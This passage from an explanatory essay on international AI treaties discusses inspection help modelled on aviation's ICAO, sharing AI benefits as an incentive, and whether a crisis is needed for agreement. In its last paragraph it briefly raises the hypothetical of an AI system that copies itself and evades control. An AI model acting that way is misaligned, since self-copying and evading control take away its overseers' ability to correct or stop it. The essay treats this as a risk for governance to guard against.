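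Help with inspections might be easier to provide than money. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the new organisation would inspect companies for any country that asked, so a small country would not need a full regulator of its own. Aviation again provides a precedent. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and ICAO later declared the safety concern resolved. One success doesn't show how often such help works, but it shows that a country can fail an audit because it lacks expertise rather than will.

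Countries without advanced AI often want access to the technology more than restraint. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the two most promising incentives for joining a treaty. Sharing might also appeal to the leading countries because it would bring their companies new customers.

Sharing models could spread the abilities the treaty is meant to control. A club could reduce this danger by offering access over the internet instead of copies, because it can withdraw the access later. But a government that worries about depending on foreign companies may want its own copies.

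Offers of money and technology suit countries that can't afford to meet a standard or that gain little from it themselves. These offers are unlikely to influence a government that expects to win an AI race, because no plausible payment would match what it hopes to gain by winning.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better-designed agreements will be enough. They think rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore, perhaps after AI failures freeze financial markets or an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to binding nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks. After the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

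These cases show that a crisis can lead to agreement, but not how often it does. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and they acknowledge that crises do not guarantee progress or good rules. Countries have also reached agreements without a disaster in the relevant field. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, during a world war but not in response to an air disaster.

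A crisis would also help with some causes of disagreement more than others. It could convince a sceptical government that AI is dangerous, which might turn a race into a problem of trust that verification could solve. It would do less to reduce free-riding, because agreements in Kolstad's model shrink as countries value safety more. A crisis could also make a race worse if each side blamed the other for it.

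Chatham House recommends drafting treaties now so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. Governments could put off settling enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until a treaty was about to take effect. This would make drafting easier, but it would postpone the questions that most divide free-riders, rivals and poorer countries. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn that the opportunity created by a crisis soon passes, and governments might still be arguing about money and enforcement by then.

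Wagman's objection is more serious, because it may be too late to respond if the crisis is an AI system that can copy itself and evade control. Preparing for a crisis is sensible, but it does not require governments to wait for one. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, December 2026) calls on Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI. Krasodomski, who also co-wrote the Chatham House paper, agrees that the plan needs the United States and China.
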